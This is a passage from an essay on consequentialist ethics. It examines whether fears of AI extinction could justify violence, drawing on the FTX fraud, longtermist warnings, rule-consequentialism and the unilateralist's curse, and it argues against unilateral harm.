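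Conformity can also be a mistake, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. An engineer who notices a fault that all her colleagues have missed should report it without waiting for most of them to agree. Other people can check her report before anyone acts irreversibly, but once an attacker has killed someone, it is too late for them to check the attacker's reasoning. Leading campaigners publicly condemned the attack on Altman's home, so anyone considering another one already knows that many people with the same fears have reached the opposite conclusion.

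### Ord, MacAskill and the fraud at FTX

The two best-known longtermist books contain similar warnings. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord told readers not to take irreversible actions unilaterally, be fanatical or act without integrity, warning that one person who did any of these could damage the whole cause's reputation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill wrote that naive calculations in favour of harming people for a good end are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. The second reason doesn't depend on calculation, and it fits his view that people should give weight to moral theories they doubt.

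FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed three months after MacAskill's book came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the largest donors to effective altruism. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill had encouraged him to earn money so he could give it away. MacAskill later advised the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects.

In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors showed that he had taken billions of dollars of customers' money and spent it on investments, political donations and the debts of his trading firm, Alameda Research. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

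The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud but didn't have to decide why he had committed it. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She also testified that he would toss a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. If heads made the world 2.1 times as good, ten tosses would raise its expected value by about 60% but have a 99.9% chance of destroying it.

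Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoped for a lighter sentence, although Bankman-Fried had said similar things about such gambles in a public interview. Other evidence suggests different motives. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed with a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He has always denied that he meant to steal.

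If the ethics was a front, FTX was a familiar kind of fraud that used a good cause as cover. If Ellison's account is more accurate, Bankman-Fried knew the consequentialist arguments for honesty and had rejected them. Either way, the warnings failed to restrain him. Nobody knows how many other people they have restrained, because there is no record of the frauds people decide not to commit. But independent directors and properly separated accounts would probably have exposed the missing money early, whatever he believed about ethics.

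### A universe of happy AIs

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Critics of longtermism usually have nearly the opposite fear, that its believers will do anything to prevent extinction.

Someone who accepts the total view could reason that way. The eight billion people now alive are less than one part in 10⁴² of Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives, most of which would be computer minds. If this person were certain that AIs would be conscious and happy, they could therefore treat the loss of all humans as negligible, provided the AIs survived. Unlike a bomber, they might not have to break any law, because a company can often take such risks legally without asking the people it endangers.

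One reply is that hurrying would be a mistake even by utilitarian standards. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so a utilitarian who hopes for happy AIs should wait as long as it takes to get them right. This is a good argument against building AI carelessly, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that really would flourish without them.

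A utilitarian has another reason for caution, because nobody knows whether future AIs will feel anything. If they don't, replacing humanity with them would leave a universe in which nobody is happy. This argument depends on comparing the gamble with a slower path that keeps humans alive and could lead to the same future, because in the simple sum even a 1% chance that AIs will have feelings would outweigh eight billion people. Sophisticated consequentialists can add that risking everyone's lives without their agreement is the kind of harm that MacAskill's rule is meant to prevent.

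It is also unclear how many of the people who run AI companies think this way. Companies take risks for profit and out of fear of their rivals, so reckless behaviour doesn't by itself show that utilitarianism is to blame. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter counts against the idea that most staff would welcome extinction, but it is little evidence of what the few executives who decide when to train the next model think.

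### If the facts were different

Someone who believes in side constraints will object that this reasoning makes the wrongness of murder depend on the facts of each case. If one killing would save humanity, and the killer knew it, a consequentialist would have no objection left. Most consequentialists accept this but reply that nobody is ever in a position to know such a thing. Threshold deontologists would probably allow the killing too. The two views differ in ordinary cases. A deontologist can refuse to kill an AI executive without working out whether the industry would replace them, while a consequentialist would have to work that out first unless they had already adopted a firm rule.

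The restraint may also give way as the stakes rise. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) defends rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by the set of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. His rules forbid killing and stealing, but they also include a disaster clause, which requires people to break the other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. Human extinction is a disaster, so if a small chance of it is enough to activate the clause, the other rules will hardly ever apply.

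Hooker judges a rule by what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it, and this test suggests a narrower clause. Suppose 100,000 people fear extinction and each may interpret the clause alone. If one in 10,000 of them wrongly decides each year that it permits violence, there will be ten attacks a year. A clause limited to dangers that any bystander could recognise would still let someone break down a door to put out a laboratory fire, but it would not cover a forecast that experts dispute. Its defenders have to accept that it would forbid a lone person from acting on such a forecast even if the forecast turned out to be right.

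### Whether consequentialists mean what they say

Outsiders may suspect that public condemnations of violence hide a private calculation, and Sidgwick gave them some reason to. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams later called such views "Government House utilitarianism", comparing their holders to colonial officials who didn't trust their subjects with the real reasons for a policy. Leaders of a movement who agreed with Sidgwick would publish the same condemnations as leaders who sincerely opposed violence.

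People's actions are better evidence. PauseAI's moderators warned the suspect before the attack, when nobody outside the group was paying attention, and the hunger strikers have endangered only themselves. Campaigners also have a selfish reason to prevent violence. Yudkowsky thought it made sense for society to penalise factions that seem to benefit from violence, because leaders could otherwise send assassins and disown them.

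But this only gives leaders a reason to prevent violence that people might trace to them. Someone who believes they could act undetected needs a rule they would follow even in secret, and Sidgwick's view doesn't guarantee one. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument handles this case better, because a corrupted mind would also find it convenient to believe that nobody will find out.

### Individuals and governments

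These arguments apply more strongly to a lone attacker than to a well-informed government. A state can consult thousands of experts and hear objections before it acts, and its citizens may have authorised it to use force. Yudkowsky relied on this difference when he rejected private violence but supported lawful enforcement of a treaty. One commenter replied that states don't always follow their own rules, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I as a case in which the Crown was the side breaking them.

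Governments are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful air strike would save humanity, the chance that at least one orders it is about 37%. Requiring several governments to agree would lower that chance, but only if they don't all rely on the same mistaken forecast.

Officials' judgement is also as corruptible as anyone else's, and they have more power to act on their mistakes. India's sterilisation drive far exceeded its target, although the government had plenty of experts and statistics.
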